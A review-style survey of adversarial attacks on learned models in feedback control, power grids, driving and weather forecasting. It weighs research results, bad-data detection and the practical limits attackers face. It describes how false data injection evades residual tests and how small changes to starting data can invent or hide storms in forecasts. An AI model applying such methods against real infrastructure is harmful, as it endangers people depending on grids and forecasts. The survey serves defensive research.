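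Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose another geometric explanation for why small changes can upset a prediction. They examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with over 90% confidence. For a standard network whose inputs are 3,072 numbers, this set had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Almost any image would then be a small change away from one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but this correlation does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

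None of these results shows that robust classifiers are impossible. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem in which every accurate network of a certain size is vulnerable on some data, while a larger network is both accurate and stable on the same data. The existence of such a network does not mean training will find it. Salvatore and colleagues note that after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

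### From one error to a lasting deviation

The one-variable plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), shows what a loop does with a wrong reading. Suppose the controller u = −0.7x receives x + e instead of x, where the error e is never larger than ε. Then

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.7e(t).

The deviation is a weighted sum of past errors, just as the classifier's score was a weighted sum of measurements. The latest error has weight 0.7, and the weight halves with each step back in time, to 0.35, then 0.175, and so on. The worst case is again ε times the sum of the weights. Since 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + … = 1.4, the lasting deviation is at most 1.4ε, however long the loop runs.

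A sensor that always reads too high by ε produces this worst case. The plant settles at −1.4ε, while the display shows only −0.4ε. Independent random errors partly cancel, so noise with a standard deviation of σ leaves a deviation of about 0.8σ.

The difference between noise and a constant error is much larger in a slow loop. With the gentler controller u = −0.21x, the deviation shrinks by only 1% per step, so old errors hardly fade. Noise then causes a deviation of about 1.5σ, while a constant error of ε causes a deviation of 21ε. A slow loop adds up many past errors much as a large classifier adds up many inputs, so a gentler controller is not necessarily safer.

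Suppose the controller u = −0.7x uses the score from the start of this section as its estimate of x. A chosen change of 0.05 in each of the 1,000 measurements shifts the estimate by 0.5. If this shift persists, the plant ends up 0.7 from its target, whereas random changes of the same size leave a typical deviation of about 0.013. The chosen change has about 32 times the effect of a random one on a single prediction and about 55 times the effect in the loop.

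### A small error in the controller itself

Now suppose the measurements are perfect, but a network replaces the controller and imitates it imperfectly. For |x| up to 0.02, the network follows u = −2.5x. Beyond that, it follows −0.7x − 0.036 for positive x and −0.7x + 0.036 for negative x. Four ReLU units are enough to build it. Its command never differs from the correct one by more than 0.036. If the actuator can deliver 10 units in either direction, that is 0.36% of its maximum, which would look like excellent accuracy in a test report.

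Near the target, however, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 2.5x(t) = −1.3x(t). The deviation changes sign and grows by 30% at every step. Starting from 0.001, it passes 0.02 after 12 steps. The other formula then applies, and the system settles into oscillating indefinitely between 0.024 and −0.024. The actuator has to reverse at every step, with commands of about 0.053 in magnitude.

The slope of the controller at the target determines whether the plant comes to rest there. In this plant, any slope steeper than −2.2 makes a small deviation grow. A small average error, or even a small worst-case error, doesn't rule this out, because a function can stay close to another and still be much steeper. Conversely, the controller u = −1.2x differs from the original by 5 units at x = 10, but brings the plant to its target in a single step.

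The small error still limits the damage. A command that is wrong by at most 0.036 can cause a lasting deviation of at most 0.036 + 0.018 + 0.009 + … = 0.072, whatever the network's slope. If the plant can tolerate deviations of 0.1, the oscillation may wear out the actuator but is not dangerous.

This limit depends on the feedback that keeps correcting the plant. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) also treats a network's error as a disturbance of the command, but calculates how far the plant could drift from the controller's forecast if nothing corrected it along the way. If the plant can magnify a difference in state by Lₓ per step and a difference in command by Lᵤ, the gap after n steps is at most Lᵤε(Lₓⁿ − 1)/(Lₓ − 1). In the example, with Lₓ = 1.2, Lᵤ = 1 and ε = 0.036, this bound is 0.93 after 10 steps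 and about 43 after 30. The method is conservative, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that its safety margins can grow with the length of the forecast, in extreme cases until no feasible plan remains.

Both lessons of the example hold more generally. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) studied networks that imitate *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, they proved that a linear plant stays near its target if the network's worst-case error is small enough. If the slope of the error near the target is also small enough, the plant settles there.

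Fabiani and Goulart tested six simulated systems of masses, springs and dampers. All six networks met the condition on the error, but only four met the one on the slope. The other two had slopes of 1.49 and 0.8, well above their limits of 0.14 and 0.1. Both still performed almost as well as the original controllers over 1,000 starting states. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing one doesn't prove that a loop is unstable. However, the simulations stopped once the state was within 0.001 of the target, so they could not have shown an oscillation smaller than that.

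A designer can sometimes do without the condition on the slope. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) designed a controller for a DC-DC power converter, a device that changes one direct voltage into another, to tolerate command errors of up to 0.1. They trained a network to imitate the controller and computed the largest difference between their commands over the operating range, which was 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the converter is guaranteed to stay within its limits and end up in a small region around its target, though not to come to rest.

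### Where perturbations come from

Not every disturbance is a small error with a known maximum. The table applies six kinds to the one-variable plant with u = −0.7x.

| Origin | What happens to the input | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A new, independent error at every step | A deviation about 0.8 times the typical error |
| Sensor bias | The same error at every step | A deviation of 1.4 times the error |
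| Delay | The reading is correct but old | One step late: the plant still settles, with some oscillation. Two steps late: oscillations grow by about 6% a step |
| Missing data | No reading arrives, and the controller sends no command | The deviation grows by a fifth per step, as without any controller |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The reading is correct, but the plant has changed | If the plant's factor rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the deviation grows by a tenth per step |
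| Attack | Someone chooses the error, perhaps on many sensors and over many steps | Up to 1.4 times the largest error the attacker can cause |

A fixed limit ε suits sensor bias well but noise less well, because very large errors may be rare but still possible, and the designer has to decide which ones to leave out. For an attack, ε is an assumption about what the attacker can reach and change without being noticed. An attacker with full control of a sensor can make it report any value.

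The error in a delayed reading is the distance the plant has moved since the reading was taken. This distance grows with the deviation, so ε has no fixed value and the limit of 1.4ε guarantees nothing. Missing data cause a similar problem if the gap is long, because an unstable plant is then left without control. One lost reading does little harm, since the next command halves the deviation again.

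Unfamiliar conditions are perhaps the hardest case, because they can upset a prediction even when the measurement error is zero. A proof that the network's output hardly changes when its inputs change by 0.05 would still be correct, but the plant it was meant for would have changed. Experiments are needed to find out how often each kind of disturbance causes trouble in real grids, vehicles and forecasts.

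### When the output should change

Sensitivity to an input change is a fault only when the correct output stays the same. A controller that ignores its inputs, like the network in the previous section that always outputs zero, is perfectly robust but useless. In the example, the deviation shrinks only if the controller's slope is steeper than −0.2.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected a classifier to give the same label after a tiny input change only in problems with well-separated classes, and a safety limit rarely separates states so clearly. Bastounis and colleagues give an extreme example, a sphere whose northern half is one class and whose southern half is the other. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of random points on a sphere of radius 1 lie within 0.1 of the equator, so a small change to almost any input can change the answer of even a perfectly correct classifier.

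A requirement that no small change ever alter the label is therefore impossible to meet near a real limit. A one-sided requirement is more useful. Suppose a current becomes dangerous at 100 units and the measurement can be wrong by 2. An alarm that sounds at a reading of 98 or more never misses a dangerous current, although it may sound when the true current is 96.

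## What have experiments on power systems shown?

Researchers have made many kinds of learned grid model fail by slightly changing the models' inputs. In a few simulations, the failure went on to overload a line or push voltages outside their limits. Random changes of similar size usually did far less harm. Almost all the experiments used small simulated grids and assumed an attacker who could read and alter many measurements at once, so the main dispute is whether anyone could carry out such an attack on a real grid. The answer depends partly on a check that control rooms already apply to their measurements.

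### How a control room rejects bad measurements

Grid measurements have to agree because they describe the same physical network. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation and leave on two lines that carry 60 and 40. Three meters measure these flows, although any two readings are enough to calculate the third. If the first line's meter shows 66, the readings no longer add up, and at least one must be wrong.

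*Bad-data detection* turns this into a statistical test. A conventional state estimator finds the state that best fits all m measurements. For each one it then computes the *residual* e, the difference between the reading and the value that the estimated state implies, and divides it by the meter's typical error σ. The test adds up the squares:

J = (e₁/σ₁)² + (e₂/σ₂)² + … + (eₘ/σₘ)².

If J exceeds a threshold, the operator discards the readings or looks for the faulty one. In the example, the best fit spreads the 6-megawatt mismatch evenly, leaving a residual of 2 megawatts on each meter. With σ = 1 megawatt, J is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The threshold for one surplus measurement and a false-alarm rate of 5% is 3.84, so the test rejects the readings.

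False readings can still pass if the mismatch is below about 3.4 megawatts, which keeps J under the threshold. Errors of any size also pass if the readings are consistent with each other. For example, if an attacker raises the first line's reading to 66 and the incoming flow's to 106, the sums agree and J is zero. Engineers call this attack *false data injection*. The attacker has to know the network and control every meter whose reading must change, but the attack works even if the target has no learned component.

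### Classifying events and instability

Phasor measurement units are sensors on the American grid that take 30 readings a second. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models* (2022), Cheng, Yamashita and Yu used real recordings from 179 of these sensors in the east of the country and 41 in the west. Their four neural networks classified 12-second samples as normal operation or one of three kinds of disturbance. The attacker knew each network completely and could alter every reading. On a scale where a typical reading is about 1, changes of 0.1 reduced all four networks' accuracy to below 50%.

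A more efficient search looked for the smallest change that would cause a wrong label, and that change averaged only 1% to 4% of the signal's overall size. Two refinements to the network's design roughly doubled the change needed. Voltage disturbances were the hardest to disguise, probably because they show up as large, sudden jumps. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the altered readings would pass bad-data detection or how an operator would respond to a wrong label.

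A wrong label does most harm when it hides a real fault. In *A Practical Adversarial Attack on Contingency Detection of Smart Energy Systems*, Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis (2021) simulated an attacker who damages a generator and conceals it. Their test grid had nine *buses*, the nodes where lines, generators and consumers connect. The attacker could see only the inputs and outputs of the learned fault detector. Voltage changes of at most 0.01 *per unit* (1% of the nominal voltage) were enough to disguise the fault. They tested a single fault on a very small grid.

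Song, Tan and colleagues, in *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid* (2021), needed far larger changes to mislead a network on a bigger grid. They simulated 6,536 faults on a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid. The network read one second of voltages after each fault and predicted with 99.5% accuracy whether the grid would recover. Random voltage changes of up to 0.2 per unit, most of them at that limit, reduced the accuracy only to 99.3%, while changes chosen to mislead the network, with the same limit, reduced it to 45.4%.

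A change of 0.2 per unit is large, since the voltages of a stable grid settle within 0.1 per unit of the nominal value. The attacker also needed access to many buses. With access to 15 of the 39, no method lowered the accuracy below 84%, but with access to 20, the most effective method lowered it to 45.5%.

### From a false estimate to a wrong command

Local distribution grids have few sensors, which makes conventional state estimation difficult and learned estimators attractive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2023) traced the effects of an attack on such an estimator through to the grid's voltage. Their simulated grid had 33 main buses and used consumption data from 390 American apartments. A group of neural networks used 210 readings to estimate the voltages at the 27 buses without voltage sensors.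 Without an attack, the estimates revealed every voltage outside its limits and raised no false alarms.

Afrin and Ardakanian compared two attacks on a voltage estimator. In both, the attacker could read and alter all the readings and see the estimator's output, but did not know how the estimator worked internally. The first attack changed every reading by 0.11 in the units of the data. The second left the steadiest readings alone, which made it possible to change the others by 0.3 and still usually avoid detection. In both cases, at least 95% of the altered sets of readings passed bad-data detection. Under the second attack, the estimator missed a third of the real voltage violations and raised a false alarm for 27% of the acceptable voltages.

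Afrin and Ardakanian then connected the estimator to a transformer with a *tap changer*, which raises or lowers the voltage in steps. On a simulated day without an attack, the controller corrected one low voltage in the morning and made no further changes. The first attack caused 13 unnecessary tap changes, which wear out the equipment, but no voltage violations. The second caused 74 unnecessary changes and 23 violations.

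The second attack also worked on an estimator that looks up the most similar past readings instead of using a neural network. The estimator's accuracy in detecting violations fell from 99.5% to between 31% and 72%, depending on which model the attacker used to prepare the changes.

The bad-data test in this experiment was probably easier to pass than a typical one. Afrin and Ardakanian set each σ from how much a reading varied over a day, whereas the standard formula uses the meter's error. Consumption changes between night and evening by much more than the error of a working meter. A larger σ makes J smaller, so a test based on meter error might have detected many of the altered readings. The experiment shows convincingly how an estimation error can become a voltage problem, but the 95% figure may not apply in a real control room.

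### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximize a numerical reward. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used the standard algorithms A2C and PPO to train two such controllers to regulate voltage by adjusting generators and batteries. The reward was negative, with penalties for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. The attacker could alter a controller's inputs by up to 5% and observe its responses, but not its internal workings.

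Chen and colleagues also attacked a conventional model predictive controller, which used a simplified physical model of the grid. The table gives average rewards over 200 tests on the 39-bus grid. Values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | No attack | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Learned (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

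The A2C controller matched the conventional one in normal operation but lost almost seven times as much reward under attack. In a separate test on a six-bus grid, altered readings led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand. This overloaded a line for more than 8 of the 24 simulated hours.

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent in *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a competition series in which agents keep a simulated grid running by switching lines and rearranging substations. The attack cut the average reward by 79%. The average survival time fell from 17.9 steps to 4.9, but the standard deviation between runs was 138 steps, so this difference could be due to chance. The agent lasted only 18 steps on average even without the attack, so the test also provides little evidence of how a good agent would cope.

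Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a stronger agent from the same competition series. The agent ran a 14-bus grid in five-minute steps for up to 28 simulated days. Its reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random sensor failures and errors, though it needed more actions. Both measures also stayed above 90% when an attacker altered the readings by up to 10% at every step, and the agent changed fewer than two decisions per thousand steps.

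A third attacker, which had learned when and how to attack, reduced the agent's reward and survival time to less than 30% of normal. It changed about 53 decisions per thousand steps. However, it could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, errors that bad-data detection is designed to catch. The experiment does not separate the effect of these errors from the effect of good timing, so it is not evidence that small changes alone can make this agent fail.

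All these agents worked in simulators that leave out much of a real grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the gap between the competition's test cases and real grids a significant challenge.

### Forecasts made from outside data

After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, and each stage must match what the available generators can supply. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) examined what happens if the demand forecast used to plan these stages is wrong. They altered a few of the weather readings used by a learned forecast, as an attacker might. They then made a restoration plan from the false forecast and simulated it with the actual demand on a 123-bus distribution grid.

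Some stages of the plan were impossible because the generators either could not supply the real demand or could not change their output quickly enough. This can leave hospitals or other critical customers without power. Chao and colleagues also designed a version of the attack for someone who can query the forecasting service but knows nothing about how it works internally.

This route matters because weather data often come from outside companies over ordinary communication links. The residual test compares electrical measurements with one another, so it cannot check temperature or wind speed. An operator could compare several weather services instead, but an attacker might keep the changes within the normal differences between them.

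*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) studied attacks on electricity price forecasts, which factories use to shift consumption to cheaper hours. Larger changes to the data caused larger forecast errors but were also more likely to be noticed, so avoiding detection limits the damage an attacker can do. The study put the limit for a stealthy attack at a rate of 0.1 on its scale.

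### Wrong answers from correct readings

A learned model can also fail on accurate inputs. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) examined a graph neural network used as a fast substitute for the power-flow equations, which determine the voltages and flows throughout a grid. The network had about 7.5 million parameters and had learned from 48,600 solved cases on a 14-bus grid. Parker searched for operating conditions where its answers differed most from the equations' solutions and found errors of up to 0.08 per unit in voltage and 3.7 per unit in reactive power.

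In a second search, Parker looked for the smallest departure from a training case that would make the network miss a dangerous voltage. A miss meant that the network predicted at least 0.94 per unit, the lower limit, when the true voltage was 0.90 or less. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough. The network's mean squared error was 0.7 across the conditions that the two searches found, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

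Many of these conditions had voltage settings near their lower limit, and Parker suggests adding more such cases to the training data. The search kept all consumption fixed and could stop at a local worst case, so even larger errors probably exist.

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) applied a similar search to neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off. A grid operator may switch off lines when the risk of wildfire is high, because some could start a fire. Finding the best choice for a 118-bus grid takes more than 15 hours, so Chevalier and colleagues trained networks to choose much faster. They then looked for combinations of demand and fire risk in which the network's choice would leave the most demand unserved, even after the operator had adjusted the generators as well as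 possible.

On grids of up to 118 buses, this search always found larger losses than random sampling did. The largest loss it finds is a guaranteed lower limit on the worst case. An upper limit would require a proof, such as the guarantees that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis have developed for grid networks.

Bad-data detection does not protect against either kind of failure, because the readings are correct and agree with the physics. An unusual day can cause a failure without any attacker. The experiments do not show how often such days occur, but an operator can guard against these failures by checking the network's answer with the exact power-flow equations whenever there is time.

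### Could a real attacker do this?

Song and colleagues worked out what six well-known attack methods would require. Four of them compute a different change for each set of readings. To use these, an attacker would have to intercept the voltages from the whole grid, calculate the change and replace the readings before the classifier received them. Song and colleagues consider this much less credible than an attack on images, where the attacker can study the scene in advance. An attacker with full control of the control centre's data would have no reason to do this, since falsifying the classifier's answer would be easier.

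The two *universal* attacks survived this analysis. They add a pattern prepared in advance to the incoming readings, so the attacker need not see the live voltages. One reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 62.8% as the number of compromised buses rose from 15 to 20, and the other from 99.2% to 50.0% as it rose from 20 to 25. Song and colleagues conclude that these attacks are as credible as false data injection but require control of about half the buses. They also found that training the classifier on adversarial examples limited the loss of accuracy to 3.6 percentage points.

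Song and colleagues judged how credible an attack was by the access an attacker would need, and did not run bad-data detection. Such detection might catch their universal patterns, because the researchers searched only for patterns that would fool the classifier. In false data injection, the attacker also makes changes that do not depend on the current readings, but chooses them to fit the power network's equations.

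In their review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that physical laws link the quantities in a grid, whereas the pixels in an image can change independently. They cite a finding that power balance, operating limits and bad-data detection together make learned security assessments harder to fool. An attacker who cannot reach some meters may find no consistent set of false readings. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that image attacks are not effective when simply transferred to learned detectors of false grid data.

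Few of the experiments described so far included this obstacle, as the table shows.

| Study | Test system | What the attacker needs | Bad-data detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Recordings from 41 and 179 sensors | All readings and full knowledge of the classifier | Not tested |
| Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis | 9 buses | Voltage readings and the detector's output | Not tested |
| Song and colleagues, universal attacks | 39 buses | About half the buses and some training data | Not tested |
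| Afrin and Ardakanian | 33 main buses | All readings and the estimator's output | At least 95% passed a lenient test |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 and 39 buses | The controller's inputs and responses | Assumed to pass because changes are small |
| Tjhay and colleagues, constant attack | 14 buses | The agent's inputs and responses | Assumed to pass up to 10% |
| Chao and colleagues | 123 buses | Weather inputs and answers from the forecaster | Does not cover weather data |

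Chen and colleagues offer another defense of such tests, arguing that even without an attacker, a chosen perturbation can represent the worst possible measurement noise. This is reasonable for a controller with a few inputs, or for an error that affects many sensors in the same way. It is less reasonable for independent noise on hundreds of inputs, which mostly cancels out.

Someone who controls half the meters could also mislead a conventional control room, so the important question is how much easier a learned component makes the attack. Afrin and Ardakanian argue that a learned component removes the attacker's need to know the layout of the grid, although their attacker needs access to every sensor. Chen and colleagues' comparison with the model predictive controller gives more direct evidence, since both kinds of controller faced the same limit on changes and the learned ones lost far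 more. This single experiment suggests that learned components can add a weakness of their own.

The attacks in the table have been tried only on small test grids, so it is hard to predict what would happen on a national grid with thousands of buses. An attacker may need to change each input less to fool a model that has more inputs. But reaching half of those inputs would mean compromising thousands of meters in different places, perhaps with different owners and security systems.

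An attacker who cannot reach the live data might corrupt the training data instead. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) examines learned optimisers for power grids. It points out that false training data can affect every answer until someone retrains the model, whereas a false input affects only one. Bad-data detection on live measurements would not reveal the cause, because the inputs would be genuine.

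### Real incidents

None of the studies described here, the latest from August 2026, reports a real grid incident traced to a perturbed learned model. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions two cyberattacks as reasons for concern, one on three Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and one on a major American provider of load forecasts in 2018. Both show that attackers can get into such companies, but neither is evidence that anyone has altered a learned model's inputs to cause errors.

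The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a forecast that someone has shifted by a few percent looks much like an ordinary bad forecast. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a record of the data the model received and an independent copy of the same data from the source.

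## What have experiments on transport and weather forecasting shown?

Learned driving models have crashed in simulation when other cars behaved in a hostile way, and a commercial system has crashed on real roads in ordinary conditions such as sun glare. In weather forecasting, researchers have made tiny changes to a model's starting data that caused it to predict false hurricanes or miss real ones. Yet a learned model made the best hurricane track forecasts of 2026. These results are compatible because the researchers chose their changes deliberately, and ordinary measurement errors are very unlikely to form the same pattern.

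### From a wrong image to a wrong manoeuvre

A misread image is harmless if the car still drives safely, so the most informative experiments let the model control the car. In a *closed-loop* simulation, each command moves the simulated car and changes the next image. *AD²* (2026) used closed-loop simulation to test existing attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser, two publicly available research models that drive directly from sensor data. The simulator ran at 20 steps a second and recorded the car's distance from the centre of its lane at each step, as well as how much of the route it completed and a penalty for infractions.

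*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates the failures further, into collisions, departures from the road, deviations from the planned route and unnecessary stops. An attack that stops a car may shorten the completed route as much as one that steers it off the road, but steering it off the road is usually far more dangerous.

Other road users can cause a driving model to fail without tampering with its sensors. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, among hostile simulated vehicles, and both models drove notably worse. In one scene, UniAD planned a path that began to avoid the other vehicle, but collided anyway. A skilled human driver might also crash in some of these situations, so worse driving is not by itself evidence of a fault in the network.

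### Why one bad frame seldom matters

Suppose a car's software estimates where the lane is by combining 80% of its previous estimate with 20% of the newest camera reading. If a single frame places the lane 1 metre too far to the left, the estimate moves by 20 centimetres. After ten correct frames, or half a second at 20 frames a second, only 2 centimetres of the error remain. But if every frame contains the same error, the estimate is off by 89 centimetres after ten frames and eventually approaches the full metre.

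Missed objects follow the same pattern. Suppose the software drops a vehicle from its list only after five misses in a row, and the network misses it in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in any given five frames is one in 100,000. But when the sun shines into the camera, glare affects every frame, so five misses in a row may be almost certain.

Averaging over more frames also delays the response to real changes, which limits how many frames a designer can use. In the example, if the lane really shifts by a metre, the estimate has moved only two thirds of a metre after five frames.

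Errors can also accumulate as the car moves. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car whose heading is wrong by one degree drifts sideways about 2 centimetres per frame and 44 centimetres per second. Normally, later images show the drift and the controller steers back. But when the car is far from the middle of its lane, its camera may record images of a kind that was rare in the training data. This feedback-induced distribution shift can make each command worse than the last.

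### False reports to traffic systems

Attacks on traffic management mostly cause delays. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other on three simulated road networks, one of them modelled on Sioux Falls in South Dakota. The attacker falsified vehicle-routing data. It was 11% to 22% more effective than the best of the other attacks, measured by total travel time. The trained defence was 4% to 34% more robust than the best alternative. Each simulation ended after a fixed time, which limited the measured delay, so a longer attack might do more harm.

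*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) examines a learned signal controller at a simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length and the longest current wait for each of eight lanes. The attacker can change the reported queues by up to 4, 10 or 20 vehicles per lane. The experiment measures waiting times on the attacker's approach separately from those on the other three, which would reveal a driver getting a faster green light by making others wait longer.

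Twenty invented vehicles in a lane is a conspicuous change, and a camera or a detector in the road could show that the report is false. Signal equipment also normally prevents conflicting green lights, even if the controller requests them. With this protection, a controller given false data can cause long queues but is much less likely to cause a collision.

### Crashes in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and software. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an *engineering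 analysis*, a more detailed stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

FSD includes a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detection system therefore gave drivers little protection, because it failed in the same conditions as the driving software.

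The cause is less certain. NHTSA wrote that the data "raise concerns", which is weaker than finding a defect in the system. It has not established how much of the problem came from the cameras, the learned image recognition or the rest of the software. It is plausible that radar would have prevented the crashes, since Tesla began removing it from its cars in 2021, but this is also an inference. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

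Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported as a result. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents. In July 2026, it was still asking Tesla for information (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Public information about the fatal crash in Arizona on 28 November 2023 comes mostly from the press. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Tesla using FSD struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Her family's lawsuit ended in a settlement, so the explanation that glare had hidden her from the cameras was not tested at trial. The crash may have had several causes, since a person standing on a motorway is also an unusual sight and a driver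 was supposed to be watching the road.

### How a learned model forecasts the weather

A weather model also runs in a loop, with each forecast becoming the input for the next. Its input is a grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and other values that describes the atmosphere at one moment, and its output is the values on the same grid some hours later. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design, in which a neural network learns to forecast in steps of 6 to 24 hours from about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

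GenCast, a leading learned model from Google, forecasts the weather in 12-hour steps, each based on the two most recent states. It begins each step with random noise and gradually turns the noise into a forecast, so repeated runs give an ensemble. Even at a coarse resolution of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, a single state contains more than 5 million numbers.

The model's starting state comes from data assimilation, in which satellites supply about 90% of the observations. The model then receives no corrections until forecasters start a new run from newer data, so an error in the starting state can grow for days, like a deviation in a plant without a controller.

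Grid operators use these forecasts to predict how much power wind and solar farms will produce. Below its maximum output, a wind turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast that is 10% too high overstates the power by about 33%. The operator may then schedule too few other generators. Reservoir managers who release water to make room for a storm that never comes lose that water, but if they don't prepare for a storm that does come, the reservoir may be too full to hold the flood. Officials may also use hurricane forecasts to decide whether to evacuate a city.

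### Inventing and hiding storms

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) asked whether an attacker could control GenCast's forecasts by slightly changing its starting data. They randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and random dates in 2022. For each, they searched for changes that would make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain two days later.

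| Forecast | Added noise needed for an extreme event | Average rise with 0.25% added noise | Chance of detecting the smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain | Below 0.05% | 221 mm in 12 hours | 0.20% |

A rise of 30.7 metres per second in the average wind over 12 hours is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. The attack could also hide real disasters. Imgrund and colleagues removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. Their false forecast for the European heat wave of 2006 was colder than intended, with only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer.

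The percentages Imgrund and colleagues report measure how much the attack adds to the errors already present in the starting data, not the share of readings altered. They describe the attack as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the changes can cover the whole globe. The squares of independent errors add, so a change about 7% as large as the existing error raises the total by only 0.25%, since √(1 + 0.07²) is about 1.0025. The changes are small, but the experiment did not show that an attacker needs to reach only one reading in a thousand, as the paper's description suggests.

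The detection rates apply to the smallest changes that produced an extreme event, not to the larger ones behind the most dramatic forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues used a statistical test of whether the data contained more noise than usual. They assumed that the defender knew the usual amount exactly, which favors the defender because real forecasters know it only roughly. But the test ignores how the changes are arranged on the map, and a test for unnatural patterns might detect more of them.

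An attacker would also face obstacles that the experiment left out. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid directly, whereas a real attacker could reach only the observations, which data assimilation then blends with other sources. They justified their limit on the size of the change by estimating that each of about 100 weather satellites contributes, on average, more than 1% of the total observation error, and they allowed the attacker a quarter of that. This estimate makes the size of the change plausible, but it doesn't show that someone controlling one satellite could produce the exact pattern the attack needs.

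The attacker also needed the model's weights, which is a realistic assumption because many leading weather models are public. Without the weights, an attacker might have to try 1,000 inputs, which would take about 500 days if the forecasting service ran only every 12 hours. Because forecasters keep starting new runs from newer data, the attacker would also have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it.

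### Later tests

Studies of other learned models confirm that chosen changes matter more than random ones. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier result for FourCastNet, an older learned model. FourCastNet's developers had added random noise to the starting data, and the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original forecast. Arif and colleagues instead chose a change that made the 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because averaging many forecasts cancels much of the effect of random noise. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a meteorologist could easily notice an attack with no limit on its size, so they developed a version that changes only selected variables in one region and keeps the changes smooth.

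Attackers cannot produce every false forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes attempts to redirect the cyclone tracks predicted by GraphCast, another Google model, to targets that were on average about 440 kilometres away in one set of tests. GraphCast makes 38 forecast steps from only two starting states, and some target tracks may be impossible to produce with small changes to those states.

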